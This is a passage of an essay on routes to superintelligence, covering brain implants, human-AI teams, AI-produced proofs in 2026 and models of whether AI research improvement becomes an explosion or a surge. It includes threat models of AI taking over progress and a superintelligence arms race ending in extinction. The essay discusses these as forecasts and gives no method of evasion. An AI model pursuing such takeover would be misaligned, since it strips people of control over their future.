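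A more serious objection is that nobody can measure thoughts that never show up in behavior. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist and that only experiments can settle how large it is. But Jiang doubts that it runs thousands of times faster than behavior, because the brain evolved to control a body and because the main rhythms of mammals' brains have kept nearly the same timing even as brain volume grew several thousandfold. The evidence from rhythms is suggestive at best, since they don't measure how much someone is thinking.

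Jiang's more practical argument is that a fast implant would pick up many signals that the person does not mean to send. Adding electrodes gives the computer more signals, but these include words the person considered and rejected, actions they were about to cancel, and moods they would rather keep private. The person then has to spend attention confirming which signals are messages. More electrodes can still improve accuracy and reduce corrections, but after that the limit is how quickly the person can decide what to say.

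Sending skills into the brain has a similar problem. A pianist's ability depends on hand size, muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so a recording of one pianist's brain activity would not fit another person's body. Jiang expects stimulation to help people learn faster, but not to replace practice, and leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

The 10-bit limit is a much better argument against Musk's plan for a faster connection than against Kurzweil's plan for hardware that does some of the thinking, because most of that hardware's work would never have to pass through the slow channel. The brain already works somewhat like this, since the visual system processes enormous amounts of data and passes only a summary to conscious thought. But grandmasters still consider chess moves one at a time. Being able to weigh a thousand moves at once would be a real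 increase in intelligence, but an implant that allowed it would require the kind of additional channel that Vinge thought much harder to build. Researchers don't yet know why conscious thought handles one thing at a time, let alone how to change it.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding a healthy one

A brain implant can be worthwhile for a paralyzed person if it gives them some ability to communicate or handle objects. For a healthy person, it would have to outperform ordinary devices by enough to justify brain surgery, an objection Stock raised in 2002. Zheng and Meister argue that even many patients are better off with ordinary technology, because most paralyzed people can still speak and could control a robot with a few words.

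Even restoring lost sight has proved hard. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. In a European trial in 2025, a chip under the retina allowed most patients with one form of blindness to read letters again, but their sight remained far worse than normal.

No implant appears to have made anyone more intelligent than a healthy person. This is weaker evidence against enhancement than it seems, because researchers in these trials were trying to restore patients' speech, movement or sight. A fair test would give healthy volunteers, with and without an implant, the same hard problems and the same AI assistant, and compare their answers.

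Cursor control is the ability in which implants are closest to outperforming healthy people. Neuralink's patient was only about 2 bits per second slower than the engineers using a mouse, and a signal taken straight from the brain avoids the delay of moving muscles. An implant may well beat the mouse soon, if one hasn't already. That would greatly help someone playing a fast video game, but cursor speed is rarely what keeps a scientist from solving a problem.

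## Whether people still add anything to capable machines

Merged humans or mixed networks can become superintelligent first and stay ahead only if people improve on what the machines could do by themselves. People often do better with a machine than without one, but that doesn't show they are contributing anything, because the machine might do better still on its own. The longest record of whether people add anything comes from chess.

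### How long people helped chess programs

In 1993 chess programs could already beat almost every human player, and Vinge asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better." He wanted tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. He thought this might encourage work on intelligence amplification, just as letting computers enter had encouraged work on AI. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a program.

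Larger "freestyle" tournaments were held online from 2005 to 2008, and teams could use any computers and programs they liked. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers beat a field that included grandmasters who also used programs. Since the amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters, they presumably won by using the programs better.

Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* tried to measure how well teams of humans and computers played. Regan, a computer scientist, used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 performances by teams and 849 by programs alone, from the years of the freestyle tournaments. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's moves, which suggests that they found good moves the programs of their time missed. However, the teams' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the programs'.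 The programs that did best on this measure had more time per move than most freestyle teams, so extra computing time may have helped about as much as a human partner.

Nobody seems to have measured exactly when people stopped helping. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess teams as a model for future jobs in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. But in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he wrote that programs had for years been too strong for a partnership with a person to make sense. The person's job had usually been to decide which program to follow when two disagreed, and a program now does that too.

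Cowen's judgment is not a controlled test, and recent games can't easily confirm it. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so a small human contribution would hardly show in the results. A fair test would match a team of a person and chess programs against the same programs running alone, with extra hardware that costs as much as the person's time.

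Chess gives the merger view some support. People apparently kept helping chess programs play better for about a decade after the best program could beat the best player. That period could be much shorter in AI research, where a new generation of models takes about six months.

### What experiments on teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI working alone.

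The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better. Where people beat the AI, teams did better than either, by 0.46. Where the AI beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. For example, one group of researchers gave people an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |
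| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it can't. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

Improving on an AI's answers gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. If a question has two possible answers, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person does so. The person must be about twice as good as chance at picking out the AI's mistakes if it is right 73 percent of the time, and 50 times as good if it is right 99 percent of the time. Something similar probably happened in chess.

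These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the pattern is the same with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so teams may not have fallen further behind.

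Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI working alone. Most researchers in the field are therefore asking whether AI helps people, and their results can't show whether people help AI. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the models it covers are well behind the best of late 2026.

Individual trials show the same difference between the two questions:

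- Coding: in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had to do on their own projects. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR did not test the AI alone, and the tools of the time were much weaker than today's.
- Medicine: Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in written medical cases. Given the full text of a case, the AI models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models managed it less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without them.
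- Forecasting: Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave AI assistants to some of 991 people who were predicting future events. The assistants improved accuracy by about a quarter compared with a weaker model. This is good evidence that AI helps forecasters, but not that forecasters help AI.

Someone who favors merging could blame these results on poor communication, and Bean's trial offers some support for that. Participants often left out details that the models needed, and a richer connection might have supplied them. But a faster connection would not help someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and that inability seems to be the main problem when a person overrules a better machine.

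The more promising finding for mixed teams, from the 2026 review, is that they did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and teams might divide the work mainly on tasks that suit it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI gave less help to crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, than to other participants. The freestyle players were enthusiasts with years of practice, which may be why they could improve on a program that already played better than they did.

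The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that people and AI can only do together. Any such tasks would be the best case for mixed teams, and research is an obvious place to look for them.

### Who did what in the mathematics of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI solved many famous problems in mathematics, and several people who worked with it have described their role.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his account. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a comparable setting for the real problem. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof relied on areas of number theory that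 he says he has little mastery of, and he released it before he had learned all the mathematics around it.

Nobody ran the same project without Alpöge, so it is hard to say how much he mattered. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, produced a lesser result instead, which suggests that Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference. But new ideas had also appeared in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes that the timeline of the work begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends less than six weeks later. Supporters of the network view could fairly say that one company's AI, a mathematician and another company's AI each contributed. However, an AI that reads the literature could also have found the OpenAI result on its own.

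OpenAI's release of October 6 left much less for people to do. The company posted 722 papers on 372 math problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

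*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, and one of the most important results, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. People may have helped more in some cases than the averages suggest.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that computer scientists had worked on for decades. They found a way to compute the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention." They then verified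 the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who had the main ideas | Who or what checked the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, who had hoped to work on it since he was a student | Alpöge at first, then mostly Claude | Proof-checking software, with several people running it |
| OpenAI's October papers | People, who gave the model about 4,000 problems | An unreleased OpenAI model | Software had checked complete proofs for 42 percent by October 10 |
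| Cheapest network | Presumably the three researchers | OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra | The three researchers |

Machines are also taking over much of the checking and explaining. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes using an AI coding agent to run four checks on the proof's 17 million lines, with no errors in any of the checks. Rubinstein is also using AI systems from three companies to write a guide for human readers.

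Some mathematicians now need AI just to follow the new work. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent much of her career on a problem that OpenAI's model solved in October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reprints text messages in which she calls the paper presenting the solution "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help." People who study such proofs add to human understanding, which is valuable in itself, but the AI doesn't need that understanding to find the next proof.

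People may be less dispensable than mathematics suggests, because computers can check proofs, and AI improves fastest at work that computers can check. People still contribute a good deal to AI research, which matters more for an intelligence explosion. At Google, for example, they contribute to most code changes. But proving hard theorems was also a job for experts until 2026, so mathematics is better evidence of where things are heading than of where AI research is now.

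### Whether setting goals is enough

In all of these projects, people still decided what to work on. Some mathematicians want to make such decisions the center of their profession. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They argue that mathematicians should concentrate on understanding, judgment and vision instead of competing with machines to produce theorems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to mathematics, because asking what will happen treats them as spectators. Aaronson, who published Braverman's essay on his blog, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as "a final stronghold for human mathematicians."

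David Brin's idea that the living part of a mind could keep supplying the goals is a more general version of this argument. In Vinge's paraphrase, the computers would be a "neo-neocortex," a new layer on top of the brain's outer layer. The comparison supports the merger view because the brain already works in a similar way. Much older parts produce hunger and fear, the neocortex helps work out what to do about them, and both belong to one person. If computers did the same for the whole brain, the person would arguably be part of the superintelligence, rather than just someone it serves, even if nearly all the thinking happened in the computers.

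But "goals" can mean either what a person wants to achieve or how they choose to pursue it. Alpöge wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and he also chose which approach to try. Choosing an approach takes skill and clearly improves the work, but machines can learn that skill too. In tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude already chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, though only on small problems.

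People could still supply the goals however capable machines become, because a machine can't be better than a person at knowing what that person wants in the way it can be better at algebra. But this adds almost nothing to the system's intelligence, since someone with no mathematical training can ask for a proof of a famous conjecture.

Machines can set goals too. In the August project, Claude offered to write up a result that nobody had asked for and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The people involved could have said no, so they were still in charge. But someone who mostly approves a machine's suggestions contributes less than someone who thinks of the goals.

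### A part or a client

A client who hires an architect decides what kind of house to build and may reject several designs. The architect can't do the job properly without knowing what the client wants, but that doesn't make the client an architect. Someone who gives goals to a superintelligence might be in the same position.

In 1993 Vinge wondered whether future ethics might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. This hints at a way to tell whether a person working with a machine is part of a combined system or only a client. By that standard, a person who types a prompt is a client. Typing conveys about 10 bits per second, while roughly 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of a human brain. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens, the word-sized pieces of text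 that a model processes. A 200-word prompt would be less than 0.03 percent of that.

Besides bandwidth, it matters whether each side keeps changing what the other does. Someone who watches television receives a great deal of information without becoming part of the station. Hunger, by contrast, affects what a person thinks about, and thinking about food can make the person hungrier. Alpöge's early work with Claude was a little like this, because his ideas shaped the search and the results gave him new ideas. By the end he was mostly watching, so he seems to have moved from partner toward client within a few weeks.

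A much closer connection between brain and machine might keep people part of the system. If Kurzweil's nanobots worked as he hopes, a person's desires would change constantly in response to what the added hardware was thinking, and the combination might well count as one mind. But the person would be part of that mind because of how the two were joined, not because the living brain made the whole more intelligent. Such a mind would have no advantage in the race to superintelligence, because the same hardware could run without the brain.

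Being a client might still be very pleasant. Vinge imagined a willing slave, 1,000 times as capable as its owner, that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being.

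## Whether the change will be an explosion or a surge

Vinge's wish to become superintelligent himself would be more likely to come true if the change took decades than if it took weeks. A slow change would give people time to improve implants, test gene edits and decide what they want. In a fast change, whichever route starts first would probably reach superintelligence first. Transhumanists have argued about the speed since the 1990s, partly because they use "Singularity" to mean several things.

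### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In the 2002 letters between More and Kurzweil, Max More distinguished three meanings:

- A prediction horizon, or "wall," beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Some people put it at a fixed date, while others expect it to move further out as time passes.
- An AI takeover of progress, which he also called Moravec's Singularity. Superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind, unless it kindly "uplifts" them by uploading.
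- A surge, in which progress keeps accelerating and transforms human life quickly but without a sudden break. People could become posthuman in stages and at different times. More thought it fairly likely, for instance, that they would conquer aging before they became superintelligent.

Max More expected a surge. A surge differs from an explosion in the shape of the curve of progress, whichever kind of mind drives it. The three meanings of "Singularity" can overlap, since AI could take over progress during a surge, and a surge could still lead somewhere unpredictable. More himself thought present humans would find posthuman life largely incomprehensible.

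### The 1998 symposium on Vinge

More had first made his case for a surge four years earlier. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that most conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join a two-week argument on the Extropians email list.

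More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected it to change the world gradually, not within weeks, because it would depend on experiments, money and the cooperation of slower organizations. It would speed those organizations up a little but would mostly have to work at their pace. He looked forward to becoming superintelligent, but he did not think he could then change the world on his own.

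Hanson's own objection concerned intelligence itself. People often imagine an engineer who makes herself 1 percent smarter, then makes the next 1 percent improvement slightly faster because she is smarter. If every improvement is equally hard, the steps keep getting shorter and she becomes infinitely intelligent in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Hanson gave several examples:

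- Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of study eventually add less.
- Factory workers get faster with practice, but their gains shrink.
- Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate.
- Computers had made chip engineers far more capable, yet chips had not begun to improve any faster, because they had also become harder to design.

The chip example is the most important, because chip design is already the kind of feedback loop Good described. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, which produced steady exponential growth. Kurzweil's data instead show faster-than-exponential growth, with the doubling time shrinking over the century, but he acknowledged that spending on computers had also grown enormously.

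Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from faster growth. If everyone suddenly thought twice as fast, some kinds of work would become cheaper and the world would produce more, but this one-time increase would not necessarily make output grow any faster in later years. This is a sound objection to arguments that rely on a single gain in speed, but Good's argument relies on a series of gains, each of which brings the next one sooner.

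Vinge did not really answer either man. He told More that he expected a superfast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer." He reasoned by analogy that, just as progress sped up when humans began to test ideas in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection, it would leap again once computers could run such simulations faster than brains. Simulation would answer More's point about experiments only where it is good enough to replace them. Vinge's reply to Hanson was mostly about whether humans could understand superhuman minds and did not discuss improvements getting harder. Hanson complained on the email list that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

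Vinge took diminishing returns more seriously than these replies suggest. His scenario "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law," in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, is an extreme case. When he ranked the possible outcomes during the email discussion, he put "no Singularity" second, behind a very sudden takeoff from networks of small devices and ahead of both intelligence amplification and Stock's Metaman.

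He also suggested judging which future was coming by how programmers built large systems. If they kept engineering them to behave predictably, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology, a Singularity was likely. Developers now train neural networks whose behavior they can't fully predict, so a Singularity is likely by Vinge's test, though the test can't distinguish a surge from an explosion.

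Vinge agreed with another participant, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, that nothing would literally become infinite. Benford had pointed out that adding a single "resistive term" to the equations, to represent whatever slows the process down, removes any singularity.

### The equations of Kurzweil and Moravec

In 1999 Kurzweil and Moravec discussed by email what shape the curve would have, and Kurzweil included their mathematics in his letters with More. He had started from two assumptions. The power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers. If W stands for knowledge, and the constants are left out, this means:

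dW/dt = W

Moravec thought a forecast of exponential growth in knowledge was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Suppose a better algorithm halves the work, a better chip layout doubles the computing from the same number of gates, and a better circuit fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together, they make the computer eight times as powerful. If every invention worked like this, computing power would grow exponentially with knowledge, and both would become infinite on a definite date.

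Moravec admitted that many inventions replace or weaken one another, so he tried weaker assumptions. The simplest way to compare them is to raise W to a power, k:

dW/dt = Wᵏ

The exponent k determines how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the growth of new knowledge. If W starts at 1, then:

- With k = 1, W = eᵗ. Knowledge doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite.
- With k = 2, W = 1/(1 − t). Knowledge reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1.
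- With k = ½, W = (1 + t/2)². Knowledge keeps growing, but more slowly than any exponential.

For any exponent k greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 1). This takes ten times as long when k is 1.1 as when k is 2.

| Time | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | Infinite |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion | – |
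| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite | – |

In this model, whether the change is a wall or a surge depends entirely on whether k is greater than 1. The model can accommodate Hanson's objection, since k is lower if improvements get harder to find. The table also shows why the argument is so hard to settle in advance. At time 1, the curves for k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 are only about 10 percent apart, so telling them apart that early would require very accurate data.

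Spending on computers also affects the result. Kurzweil noted that if spending grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite within a finite time. If spending grows exponentially regardless of knowledge, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows faster than an ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite.

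The two men agreed that Moravec's original assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Under nearly every assumption in between, growth becomes infinite in a finite time, yet Kurzweil sided with the surge. He wrote that he found the alternative hard to imagine and assumed the formulas "stop just short" of infinity. Difficulty imagining a result is a poor reason to reject a calculation, but he was probably right, because something physical would stop the growth first.

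Max More found the analysis compelling but said he had no way to put his "braking factors" into equations. He expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones, perhaps by two years or by twenty.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out that the shape of the growth curve depends on how one measures intelligence, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, the standard rating system. But Elo is based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, and those odds have improved exponentially. The claim that AI is accelerating therefore means little unless the speaker says what is accelerating.

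### Why a wall needs ever-shorter generations

The philosopher Toby Ord, who gives the chess example in a 2026 essay, also points out that these equations describe continuous improvement, whereas AI developers release one model after another. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can fit in before any given date. Knowledge then can't become infinite by that date, however much each generation improves on the last.

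Suppose, for example, that k = 2 but improvements arrive in steps, so that each generation adds W² to W. Starting from 1, W goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At six months per generation, these five steps would take two and a half years. W grows far faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity.

Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks toward zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research needed to double the speed of the chips they run on, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky had used a very similar illustration before the 1998 debate. Hanson doubted it, because the growing number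 of people in chip research did not seem to have shortened the doubling time in proportion.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because training a new model always takes some time. The growth curve is therefore unlikely to become literally vertical for AI, and even less likely to for genetic enhancement. But a system that improved three-million-fold in two and a half years would still feel like an explosion to people living through it. The more useful question is whether each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before.

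### Estimating the exponent for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to answer that question for AI systems that can do all the work of AI research on a fixed supply of chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much thinking.

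A simple example has one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Progress fizzles.
- If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. In theory, infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

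The tipping point is r = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the last. Kurzweil and Moravec found the same tipping point. If the pace of research is proportional to software quality, and duplicated work is ignored, then k = 2 − 1/r, so k is above 1 exactly when r is.

A fizzle, in Forethought's terms, could still be dramatic. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, which fits More's surge well. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit within three months if physical limits didn't stop them.

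AI does not yet do all of this research, so estimates of r come from human work. Researchers compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several published estimates with a new one:

| Estimate | r | Likely range | k | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
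| Computer chess, cited by Tadepalli | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.80 | 15 percent longer |
| Tadepalli's own | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.07 | 4 percent shorter |
| Computer vision, cited by Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.29 | 18 percent shorter |
| Language models, cited by Tadepalli | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.47 | 28 percent shorter |

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a fizzle. Taken at face value, the estimates are slight evidence for an explosion.

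Tadepalli's own estimate is based on two growth rates. The computing power needed to get a given result from an AI falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff at leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. Efficiency is therefore growing only slightly faster than research staff.

Tadepalli also objects that the usual model lets quantity make up for quality. That model implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the research, much as More predicted. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more and more tasks.

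Capability passes this test by a wider margin, with a central estimate of 3.45, though the range is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, 49 percent of the runs led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

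Money could strengthen the loop, as it did in Kurzweil's equations. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. Benford's point applies here too, since an equation that reaches infinity must omit something.

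### What could lower the exponent

The most serious criticism is that these estimates may credit software with gains that depended on bigger computers, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns. During the years the estimates cover, companies were hiring researchers and also buying far more computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains otherwise. With a fixed supply of chips, r could therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. Economists have also tested their growth models only on economies that grow by a few percent a year, which is far from the conditions of an explosion.

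Much depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking substitutes for chips very well, so an explosion could go ahead. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems, and finds that thinking hardly substitutes for chips at all. Even a vast number of AI researchers would then achieve little without more hardware.

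*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle position, in which the need for experiments would slow progress without stopping it. It models research as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. If the amount of thinking grew a thousandfold while physical inputs stayed the same, research effort would grow by a factor of 1,000⁰·⁷, or about 126.

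Even this moderate drag could turn an explosion into a surge. In models like Forethought's, a weight of 0.7 multiplies r by 0.7. The estimate for computer vision falls from 1.4 to 0.98, and Tadepalli's from 1.07 to 0.75. Only the estimate for language models stays above 1, at 1.32. The right weight for AI research could be lower than 0.7, because chips are a large part of its cost. But Forethought argues that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, which would reduce the drag.

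The data are weak as well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the available measures of research effort and results "very imperfect." A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one estimate in a related model were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That worry is fair for any model that reports results to two decimal places. A company could learn more by giving some of its research teams extra chips and others extra AI assistance, then comparing their progress.

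But these models may also understate what AI could do. Ord points out that they mostly describe gains in efficiency, which means more copies of the same researcher, and leave out the possibility that the researchers become smarter. Smarter researchers would make it harder to defend More's view that there will be no radical break.

### Fast mathematics and a slow economy

Recent change has looked much more like an explosion in mathematics than in the economy. The wave of AI proofs in late 2026 had no counterpart in the economy as a whole.

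Someone who expects an explosion can argue that the constraints More described matter least in mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or customers, and software can check it. Once AI became good enough, progress in mathematics sped up almost immediately. AI research needs chips, but it is closer to mathematics than to medicine or manufacturing. More allowed in 1998 that advances made by reasoning alone might face fewer constraints, so the results in mathematics do not contradict him.

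Someone who expects a surge can reply with Hanson's distinction between a jump and faster growth. Mathematicians had built up a large stock of unsolved problems, and a much better model may simply have solved the ones within its reach. OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the problems it tried in October, and those are presumably harder. To show an explosion, later models would have to keep solving problems at an increasing rate even as they got harder. The theorems would also have to help people or machines build better AI, and most probably won't.

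The slow economy is not strong evidence for either side, because practice lags behind technology, as More had reminded Kurzweil. Hanson similarly argued in the 1998 email debate that there had always been more new ideas than people could put into practice. AI could therefore be improving very quickly while its economic effects lag. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the lag will end in an "industrial explosion," in which factories and other physical production also begin to grow faster and faster.

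Vinge suggested two signs that a Singularity was developing. A shortage of scientists and engineers would no longer hold back the best research organizations, and technology would cause lasting unemployment instead of moving jobs between industries. The first sign may already be appearing in mathematics, since one company's model can now attempt thousands of research problems without thousands of mathematicians.

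Max More could be right that hospitals, factories and governments will change at the pace of a surge, even if AI software improves explosively inside a few companies. That would be bad for people who hope to become superintelligent themselves, because human enhancement would have to move at the slower pace.

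## What stands in the way, and whether enhanced people should come first

Every route to superhuman intelligence needs engineers who can make it work and a society that lets them. Transhumanists disagree about which is harder to get, and some most fear an AI that works well but whose goals differ from people's.

### Software, war, habit and inequality

Vinge worried that computers would become too complex for anyone to improve. He thought people would remember the resulting stall as a golden age, although it would be the end of progress. In 1998 he suggested that the Year 2000 problem, in which old programs could not handle dates after 1999, might be the first famous case of software too complex to control. Developers have since avoided much of this difficulty by training neural networks, so it now looks like one of the smaller obstacles.

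He also feared war. He doubted that even nuclear weapons would hold technology back for long, but he imagined an arms race between two states that both believed the first superintelligence would bring final victory. They would spy on each other and, in the last hours, take enormous risks. He thought this could end in human extinction.

More's greater concern was culture. In his 2002 letters with Kurzweil, he warned that religious and cultural appeals to stability, along with fear of hubris, might lead society to rebel against change. He also worried about transhumanists who treat the Singularity as a kind of salvation that other people will bring about. He complained that many advocates of very long lives apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure aging before they died. In addition, he expected slow organizations to hold back even a superintelligence.

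The sociologist James Hughes thought transhumanists had caused some of the trouble themselves. His *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) cites a poll from that year in which 56 percent of the Extropians, More's followers, called themselves libertarians or anarchists. He thought such people had little interest in solidarity between posthumans and everyone else, so they could not answer reasonable fears about safety and fairness. He quotes Moravec's remark that what people do is irrelevant because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket." Voters who hear this have an obvious reason to oppose the project.

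Hughes contrasts the Extropians with the World Transhumanist Association, whose FAQ conceded that only the richest might be able to afford intelligence amplification at first, and that they would then grow even richer. The FAQ proposed redistribution, such as having social security pay for genetic enhancement. Hughes wanted transhumanists to go further and build a democratic movement with mass support. His criticism fits More's followers better than More himself, who had dropped the most anarchistic of his principles by 2000.

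Inequality is a bigger problem for human enhancement than for AI. A company can offer the same AI model to millions of people cheaply, but every brain implant needs a surgeon and every selected embryo needs a fertility clinic.

### Stones in the river

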